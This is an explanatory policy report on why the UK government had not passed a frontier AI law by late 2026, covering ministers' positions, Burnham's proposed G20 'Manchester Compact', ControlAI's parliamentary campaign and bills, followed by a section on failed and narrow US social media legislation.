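Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto. It then won a large majority in the House of Commons, which in Britain is usually enough to pass a promised law. Yet by early December 2026 the government had not introduced an AI bill, and the business secretary was arguing on television that one could do more harm than good.

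### From Sunak's summit to Labour's delays

Conservative ministers took the dangers of AI seriously before Labour came to power, but they did not want a law yet. In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The summit drew attention to the risk of "serious, even catastrophic harm" from advanced AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. A week earlier, Sunak had said in a speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. His government founded what is now the AI Security Institute to provide that understanding.

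Once in office, Labour became more cautious. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish" suitable legislation for the most powerful models, and its list of bills included none on AI. In 2025 Peter Kyle, Keir Starmer's technology secretary, put off a short bill on frontier models in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. That bill had not appeared when he left the post in September, and there was still no bill a year later (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*).

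Copyright was more disputed than AI safety. Musicians, authors and publishers were furious about a proposal to let AI companies train models on their work unless the rights holders opted out, and in spring 2025 the Lords and the Commons sent a data bill back and forth over the issue. By combining copyright with safety, ministers delayed legislation on safety.

In public, ministers mostly argued that AI was already regulated. Britain has no AI regulator, but existing ones, such as the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, apply their own laws when a company uses AI in their field. This works reasonably well for a bank or an employer that uses AI, but less well for the company that built the model, which may not be in any regulator's field. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that large developers can pass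 liability on to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, blamed the delay on both parties being too attached to a light approach. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (February 2026), he noted that ministers had said new laws might be needed for frontier AI, copyright and chatbots, but had published neither a draft bill nor a consultation on one. Meanwhile, they had responded to all 50 recommendations of a plan for using AI to increase growth.

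Others blamed the United States. In February 2025, Britain and the US both refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and within days ministers had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. City AM reported that by December campaigners were urging Starmer to resist pressure from the White House. The timing suggests that American pressure stopped a bill, but does not prove it. Starmer's government also wanted investment from AI companies, so it had its own reason to avoid upsetting them.

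The government may also not have been paying enough attention. Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as technology secretary, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that Britain would succeed with AI only if the government made it a top priority, and that it had not done so. She was writing about AI policy in general, including its economic benefits, but bills that the government does not prioritise rarely get parliamentary time.

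### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham gave AI a higher rank in government as soon as he became prime minister in July 2026. On 20 July he made Kanishka Narayan, who had already covered AI as a junior minister under Starmer, minister for AI with the right to attend Cabinet.

Burnham's main idea was to agree international rules before writing national ones. In September he told the United Nations that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He compared this to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Hours earlier, President Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

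Britain's dependence on the companies' goodwill was also becoming more obvious. Anthropic had declined to give the AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release. MPs called Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October to ask whether pre-release testing should be compulsory. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that the institute had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models after talks with the companies and the US government. He said it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not mention any Anthropic model.

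Narayan also argued at Labour's conference that a bill was unnecessary because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS says Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners, but this does not amount to a ban on training, and such training is unlikely to be a crime.

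Even if Narayan were right about copyright, copyright law would be a poor substitute for a safety law. A company that had paid for all its training data could still build a dangerous model. Copyright law would also do little about models trained abroad and used in Britain. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

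In October Narayan called for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). By the end of November Burnham sounded more worried, telling the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A week earlier, hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, probably using AI.

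Burnham's answer was a proposed "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree at its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
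- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the summit, but gave no timetable for a law.

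There is a reasonable case for this order, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and a common standard would spare companies from following different rules in each country. But G20 agreements are not binding, so Parliament would still have to pass a law to turn the compact into binding regulation. Starting on one only after November 2027 would leave little time before the next general election, due by August 2029. The compact also depends on governments that Burnham does not control. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports using the G20 presidency but stresses that Britain needs the support of both the US and China.

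Britain could require companies that sell models in the UK to report incidents and undergo independent checks without waiting for the G20. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats national and international action as parallel tasks and recommends five approaches together: targeted laws against known risks, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Burnham's plans are also still recent. Barker (2026) warned in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timeline "could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office.

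### Would a law cost Britain access to the best models?

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made a stronger case against legislation. He told the BBC that a law could lead companies to keep their best models out of Britain, and that this would be "counterproductive". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the same answer when asked about compulsory testing before release. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called on developers to allow independent tests before release.

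Reynolds has a point, because no British company makes leading general-purpose models. British firms need foreign models to compete, and government departments use them to defend themselves. Narayan told the Commons that AI had helped 18 departments find and address 1,352 weaknesses in their software. Losing access to these models could make the country less safe.

The best available figures suggest that regulation delays or prevents some AI model releases, but not many. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports GovAI's finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the law can explain at most the difference of four percentage points, and the British delays must have other causes. But the British market is smaller than the EU's,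 so a company might be more willing to leave it over regulation.

The answer also depends on what a law would require. A ban on releasing models without a licence would give companies more reason to stay away than a duty to report incidents, which California already imposes on some of the same companies. Reynolds's argument is much weaker against rules that developers already follow elsewhere than against strict rules that only Britain has.

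### Powers over AI in a cyber security bill

The government is still open to some binding rules. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill toughens security duties for essential services, such as health, energy and water, and extends the rules to data centres. In October Narayan said he was considering how the bill could also deal with AI, for example through reports of near misses. On 19 October the government proposed an amendment meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

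Smith thinks the new clause goes much further than that. In her reading, if an energy company or data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if based abroad. Ministers could then inspect the developer, have its models tested and penalise it if it refused. She complained that the government had introduced such broad powers so late in the bill's passage that Parliament had almost no time to examine them.

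If Smith is right, the clause is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's warning, because it would let the government do to some foreign developers what Reynolds said would drive them away. The two are easier to reconcile if ministers intend to use the power rarely and only to protect essential services. The clause would not require every frontier model to be tested before release. Its effect would depend on detailed rules that ministers have yet to write.

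The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and at the end of the month the government was still promising to pass it. Burnham admitted to the Liaison Committee that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

### Lord Holmes's bill and the ControlAI campaign

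Backbenchers and peers had started writing their own proposals long before Burnham took office. Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the Lords in 2023. It fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he introduced it again in 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also write into law principles that regulators now apply voluntarily, such as safety, fairness and transparency. It covers AI throughout the economy and does not single out frontier models or superintelligence.

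In late 2024, ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban the development of superintelligence, began asking UK legislators to sign a short public statement. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, and 125 had signed by 5 May 2026. Of those 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and peers, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

ControlAI recruited most of its political supporters through meetings. About three staff members wrote to politicians they did not know, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign on to its campaign. They held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Just under half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. ControlAI also made it easy for members of the public to email their MPs. They sent more than 10,000 emails, which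 brought in only about five to ten signatures.

These figures come from a study co-written by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good as effectively as possible. The study compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that ControlAI's is among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. It discloses an obvious potential conflict of interest. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI was able to comment on a draft. The study also recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

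The table uses the study's figures, with a yearly rate worked out from them.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Rate per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators, 93 at Westminster | 16 months | 94, or 70 at Westminster | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
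| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 Conservative MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK (global poverty) | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | – | 1–3 |
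| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | – | Unknown |

ControlAI recruited quickly, but the comparison is less favourable than the study suggests. Two of the eight campaigns did not recruit legislators, and most of the others did not work in the devolved legislatures, where ControlAI recruited a quarter of its legislators. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, while the People's Pledge recruited 87. If Zero Hour had one and a half people working on Parliament, it recruited about 30 MPs and peers a year per person, compared with about 23 for ControlAI, which had three people. However, Zero Hour also had tens of thousands of registered supporters to help, while ControlAI relied much less on public supporters.

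The study's main defence is that ControlAI had a harder subject than the People's Pledge. When ControlAI began, hardly any politicians had heard of superintelligence, and only one serving legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction risk from AI. Support for a referendum on EU membership was already widespread when the People's Pledge started. This is a fair point about superintelligence but a weaker one about regulation, because Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models months before ControlAI held its first briefing.

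Recruiting supporters is also only a means to an end. The Big Ask got a climate bill into the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign started, and the bill became law two years later. The study acknowledges that the People's Pledge contributed to the 2016 referendum. ControlAI's campaign has not yet led to a law.

One reason there is no government AI bill may be that ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers, while the government controls which bills get parliamentary time. Using official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. lgonza rightly adds that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and does not prove undue influence. Still, ministers who mostly meet companies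 will hear a lot about the costs of regulation.

### Shutdown powers, a ban and a regulator

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, drafted an amendment to the cyber security bill with ControlAI's help, based on the campaign's concerns. He and other MPs proposed the amendment, known as NC12, on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru sponsored it.

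NC12 would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for example if critical infrastructure was likely to suffer large-scale disruption or many people were in danger. The minister would also have had to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that it could have been the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The power would have been most useful against systems running in British data centres, since a minister could not use it to switch off a server in Texas. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May, but in September peers also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

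Sobel then introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and restrict work that leads up to it. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill has little chance of becoming law because it is a private member's bill without government support.

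The bill defines the systems it bans by what they could do, such as displacing or getting round the human authorities responsible for the country's security. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill in the US Senate uses a threshold of computing operations instead. A definition based on abilities still works if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, but it gives them less certainty, because a company may not know what its system can do until it has built it and may already have committed the crime.

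By mid-September more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill that same month after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. Unlike Sobel's own bill, the committee's report is mainly about harm that AI already does, such as sexual deepfakes, facial recognition in public places and prisoner profiling that affects ethnic minorities more than others. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and create a single AI regulator. Its 20 recommendations include a duty of due diligence for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, according to *UK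 government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators. Two days earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its own report, which focused on frontier AI. Sobel was behind the amendment, the bill and one of the two committee reports, so the movement in Parliament is somewhat narrower than it looks. But the business committee, led by Liam Byrne and without Sobel, reached similar conclusions about the need for legislation.

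### Where the parties stand

Labour has moved furthest from its earlier position. Its manifesto promised binding rules, but its ministers now put international agreement first and warn against a British law on frontier models. Several Labour backbenchers are among the most active supporters of such a law.

The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, has warned that AI companies "won't come here" if Britain regulates too much (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). She put more emphasis on cheaper energy and better access to capital. Some senior Conservatives disagree, including Viscount Camrose, AI minister under Sunak, who has called for binding global rules with "tripwires" that would require very powerful systems to be tested and fitted with off switches.

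The Liberal Democrats' 2024 manifesto promised a clear regulatory framework for AI across all sectors. The Greens promised a precautionary approach, closely aligned with Europe's. The published list of MPs who have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* gives a more recent picture of the smaller parties. It names 44 MPs, including two from Northern Ireland. The table counts the other 42 by the party for which they won their seats in 2024.

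| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on ControlAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 9 | 5 |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |

The Greens and Plaid Cymru are the only parties in the table whose MPs all signed. The SNP's five signatories are more than half of its small group, but they do not commit the party. Labour has the most signatories, but they are only about 6% of the MPs it elected. Some, such as John McDonnell and Rachael Maskell, have often defied their leaders on other subjects, so their support does not show that loyal Labour MPs are changing their minds. Conservative support comes mainly from the Lords, where more than a dozen of the party's peers have signed. Peers do not face elections and have less to lose by disagreeing with their leader.

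Reform UK's absence is harder to interpret, because some of its MPs may have declined to sign and others may never have had a briefing. Many Reform voters favour limiting billionaires' power over technology, so the party could find reasons to support regulation as well as oppose it.

Despite the low Liberal Democrat number, at least 22 of the party's MPs signed UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (2026), a February motion calling on the government to restrict children's access to chatbots. All four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru MPs signed it too, but only one Conservative added their name after the motion's six sponsors. Liberal Democrat MPs seem more willing to act on children's use of chatbots than on superintelligence, much like the US senators who voted unanimously for the GUARD Act in committee.

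### What a signature commits a legislator to

The chatbot motion was an early day motion, a formal way for MPs to record an opinion. The Commons almost never debates these motions, and signing one takes a moment and has no legal effect. According to the forum study, backing ControlAI's statement is much more demanding, because it means publicly supporting binding regulation on an unfamiliar subject.

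The statement is worded more cautiously than the study's summary of it. According to the study, signatories recognise AI as an extinction risk. On extinction, however, the statement reports only that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing that risk a global priority. A politician who doubts that AI could wipe out humanity can still agree that those people said so. The statement also commits its signatories to the view that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".

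On legislation, signatories support "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour had already promised, so for a Labour MP in 2025 this was close to party policy. The statement does not mention licensing, testing before release or a ban, so its supporters could disagree about all three. They can also have different priorities. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails on superintelligence (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

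Fewer politicians have backed the more specific proposals. At Westminster, 93 politicians had signed the general statement by May, more than 70 asked Burnham to support a ban in September, and 11 MPs sponsored the shutdown amendment. The groups are not directly comparable, since peers cannot sponsor an amendment in the Commons. The letter to Burnham is better evidence of commitment than the statement, because its signatories backed a particular bill that the government did not want.

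Voting against the government would test MPs' support more than signing did, especially for Labour MPs. Parties instruct their MPs how to vote on most government bills, and those who disobey can lose their chance of promotion or be suspended from the party. Any signatory who becomes a minister must also support the government's position in public. A Commons vote on NC12 would have forced Labour's signatories to choose between the campaign and their leaders, but no vote was held in the seven weeks after Sobel proposed it.

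## How did the United States try to regulate social media?

Politicians in Washington have promised to regulate social media companies since at least 2018, and both parties mostly agree that the platforms do harm. Yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on how platforms design their services or handle what users post. It had passed narrower laws on sex trafficking, TikTok's Chinese ownership and intimate images posted without consent. State governments and lawsuits did more than Congress to change how platforms treat children.

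### What Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court ruled that an investment firm could sue Prodigy, an early online service, over an anonymous user's post accusing the firm of fraud. The judge reasoned that because Prodigy moderated its message boards, it was responsible for their content, much as a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. Four years earlier another court had dismissed a similar claim against CompuServe, which did not review posts. A company that removed some bad posts was therefore in a worse legal position than one that removed none.

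Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 to change that. Its main clause bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. Courts have applied this even when the company knew about the post. A second clause protects services that, in good faith, remove material they consider objectionable.

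The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and copyright. It covers only other people's content, so a company remains liable for what it writes itself. A central dispute in the trials of 2026 was whether companies are liable for features such as autoplay.

Repealing Section 230 would do less than many of its critics expect. Most false claims about vaccines or elections are lawful, so nobody could successfully sue a platform for hosting them. Repeal would also give platforms more reason to delete anything that carried a legal risk, which is the opposite of what critics of online censorship want.

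### Scandal and hearings in 2018

In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people had installed the app, which also collected information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people.

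Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate on 10 April and to the House the next day. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook made money from a free service, Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads", and many commentators took the exchange as proof that Congress did not understand the industry. Members also had different priorities. Ted Cruz, a Republican, pressed Zuckerberg about bias against conservatives, while Democrats were more concerned with privacy and Russian interference in elections.

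The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. Congress did not pass a general privacy law, partly because of the dispute over preemption.

On the day of Zuckerberg's House testimony, Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA, a law that removed Section 230's protection from websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a site with the intention of promoting prostitution. The House had passed it by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Its main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that federal authorities had already seized under older laws a few days before.

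The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the new offence only once by 2021. Craigslist closed its personal ads soon after the vote, and sex workers said they had lost safer ways to find and check clients. Opponents of later bills often cite this as evidence that platforms respond to new liability by removing lawful material too.

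### The same complaint, opposite remedies

Most Americans in both parties distrust social media companies. In February 2024, *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) found that 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats thought these companies had too much political power. It also found that 71% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country.

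The parties disagree more about what the companies do wrong. In the same survey, 66% of Republicans but only 25% of Democrats thought it very likely that platforms deliberately censored political views. Most Republicans (71%) thought major technology companies favoured liberals, while half of Democrats thought the companies treated both sides equally.

In 2020 both main presidential candidates wanted to end Section 230. Joe Biden said Facebook was spreading claims it knew to be false. Donald Trump said the platforms were suppressing conservatives. In December Trump vetoed the annual defence act, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, but Congress overrode the veto.

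The disagreement was even clearer in 2021, after the platforms suspended Trump over the attack on the Capitol. Texas barred large platforms from removing posts for the views they expressed, and Florida limited their power to ban political candidates. In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar proposed removing Section 230 protection from platforms whose algorithms promoted health misinformation during a public health emergency. A platform might have broken the Texas law by removing a false post about vaccines, and risked a lawsuit under Klobuchar's bill if its algorithm promoted the post.

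Poll questions only about "more regulation" cannot reveal this conflict. Since 2018, Pew has asked whether "major technology companies should be regulated by the government" more, less or the same amount as they are now.

| Date | More (all) | More (Republicans) | More (Democrats) | Less (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 51% | 44% | 57% | 9% |
| June 2020 | 47% | 48% | 46% | 11% |
| April 2021 | 56% | – | – | 9% |
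| Spring 2022 | 44% | – | – | 20% |
| February 2024 | 51% | 45% | 60% | 16% |

HispanicAd's *Most Americans say social media companies have too much power*, which republishes Pew's text, shows that the parties were closest in 2020. That year, Trump and Biden both wanted to repeal the same provision, but for opposite reasons.

Overall support was the same in 2024 as in 2018, but it rose and fell considerably in between. It rose from 47% to 56% by April 2021, according to *56% of Americans support more regulation of technology companies*, an article from the New Jersey business association NJBIA. A year later it had fallen to 44%, and AllSides' *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S* (2022) reports that the decline was especially large among Republicans. Biden was president in both years, so a change of president cannot explain the fall. Republicans may have become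 more worried that officials would use regulation to influence what platforms removed.

The question also covers companies such as Apple and Amazon, so it is an imperfect measure of opinion on social media. Change Research (2026) asked 1,991 adults in late 2025 specifically about government oversight of social media platforms, and majorities in both parties opposed it. Respondents may have taken "oversight" to mean officials supervising speech.

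Restrictions for children are more popular. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of 9,750 adults in which 56% supported such a ban and 21% opposed it. Republicans (59%) were slightly more supportive than Democrats (54%). Parental consent for minors' accounts had 85% support and age checks had 78%, both higher than in 2023.

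But the wording published by Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the questions on consent and age checks were about "social media companies" requiring them. A person could want Instagram to check ages without wanting Congress to require it. The question about the ban did not specify who would impose it, though a ban on every platform would probably need a law.

### Frances Haugen and the Kids Online Safety Act

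In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal Facebook documents. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied the documents, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Facebook researchers had written in one presentation that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, a figure that applied to girls who already had such problems. Facebook objected that the survey could not prove cause and effect. Still, the documents showed that the company had studied possible harm to teenagers while publicly emphasising its product's benefits.

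Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the Democrat and Republican who led the subcommittee, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) four months later. The bill would give platforms a duty of care towards minors. They would have to take reasonable care to prevent harms listed in the bill, including eating disorders, depression and sexual exploitation, when designing features such as recommendation feeds, notifications and autoplay.

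Supporters argue that this regulates products, not speech. Critics reply that design and content are hard to separate, because whether an endless feed contributes to an eating disorder depends on what it shows. To avoid liability, a platform may therefore hide posts about dieting, including posts by people who have recovered from eating disorders. Some LGBT organisations also feared that conservative state officials would use the duty against material about gender and sexuality. Several dropped their opposition in 2024, after the sponsors removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty and left enforcement to the FTC.

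The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), combined with a children's privacy bill, by 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024. The three opponents were the Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and the Democrat Ron Wyden. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill's aim but worried about censorship. X, formerly Twitter, negotiated changes in December to address such concerns, but Johnson still did not hold a vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

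### Why two narrower laws passed

Congress acted faster on TikTok. A law signed in April 2024 gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, about nine months to sell the app's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting. The House passed a first version in March by 352 to 65. The Senate was slow to take it up, so House leaders put a revised version into a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and the Senate passed the package by 79 to 18.

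The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, accepting the government's concern that China could obtain Americans' data. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, even though large majorities in both chambers had passed the law. A deal in January 2026 moved the American service into a joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under a fifth.

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and the House passed it by 409 to 2. Critics warned that people could use false requests to have lawful images removed, because the deadline gives platforms good reason to delete images before checking whether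 the requests are valid.

Unlike KOSA, these bills became law, probably because neither made legislators decide how platforms should treat ordinary lawful posts. A Republican worried about censorship and a Democrat worried about misinformation could both support a sale of TikTok or a ban on publishing someone's nude pictures without consent. FOSTA-SESTA had also avoided that argument by dealing with a specific crime. The number of supporters does not explain KOSA's failure, since it received more votes in the Senate than the package containing the TikTok law.

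Both bills also placed little burden on American companies. TikTok's competitors stood to gain from its difficulties, and most large platforms already banned intimate images posted without consent. The bills also got past party leaders more easily. The House attached the TikTok law to urgent foreign aid, and First Lady Melania Trump supported the Take It Down Act, which made a veto very unlikely. KOSA, by contrast, would have placed a continuing duty on the largest platforms, and House leaders did not want to bring it to a vote.

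### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment, which protects free speech from government interference, limits both parties' plans. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered the Florida and Texas laws on removing posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial judgements about which posts to show. The government may not override those judgements just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

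The same reasoning would make it hard for Democrats to require platforms to remove lawful misinformation. But Kagan declined to rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave, and a state could argue that such feeds are easier to regulate because they don't express the company's opinions.

States have tested these limits with laws to protect children. The industry group NetChoice has challenged many of them, with mixed results:

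- **Arkansas:** A federal judge struck down a law requiring age checks and parental consent in March 2025.
- **California:** Appeals judges blocked a duty on companies to assess whether children might see harmful content (August 2024), but allowed most of a separate law restricting addictive feeds (September 2025).
- **Mississippi:** In August 2025 the Supreme Court let an age-check law remain in force during a lawsuit, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.
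- **Florida:** In November 2025 appeals judges let the state enforce a law that bars children under 14 from some platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15.

Texas also won a Supreme Court case in June 2025 over age checks for pornography sites. That decision is less useful to states defending social media laws, because minors have no right to see pornography but do have a right to read and discuss most other things.

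Laws about platform features have done somewhat better in these cases than laws that require companies to judge content, but the pattern is not firm. Several rulings decided only whether a state could enforce its law while the case continued. State legislators have kept pursuing regulation, and Gottfried and Anderson noted that by the summer of 2026 California was considering an age limit of 16.

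### Companies that asked for rules

In March 2019, a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post that governments should make new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and people's ability to move their data between services. Two years later he told Congress that platforms should keep Section 230 protection for unlawful posts only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing them.

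Facebook could have met that condition more easily than a small competitor, because it already employed thousands of moderators. Zuckerberg may still have believed in the proposals, and a uniform privacy law would have helped users as well as his company. But he gave up little by supporting regulation in general terms while Congress could not agree on a bill.

Facebook's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $12.6 million in 2018 to about $20 million in 2021. In 2022 the industry fought a bill from Klobuchar and the Republican Chuck Grassley that would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The bill cleared the Judiciary Committee 16 to 6 but never got a vote in the full Senate. The industry was less united on KOSA, which Microsoft, Snap and X supported and NetChoice opposed.

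Companies also try to shift duties onto each other. Meta, Facebook's parent company, supports making app stores responsible for checking ages, which would leave much of the work to Apple and Google. Meta still has access to Congress. In March 2026, Zuckerberg attended a meeting in Senate majority leader John Thune's office, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

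### The trials of 2026

While Congress argued, thousands of individuals, school districts and governments sued social media companies. The plaintiffs mostly avoided Section 230 by blaming the companies' designs, such as infinite scroll, instead of particular posts. In March 2026, in the first of these cases to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

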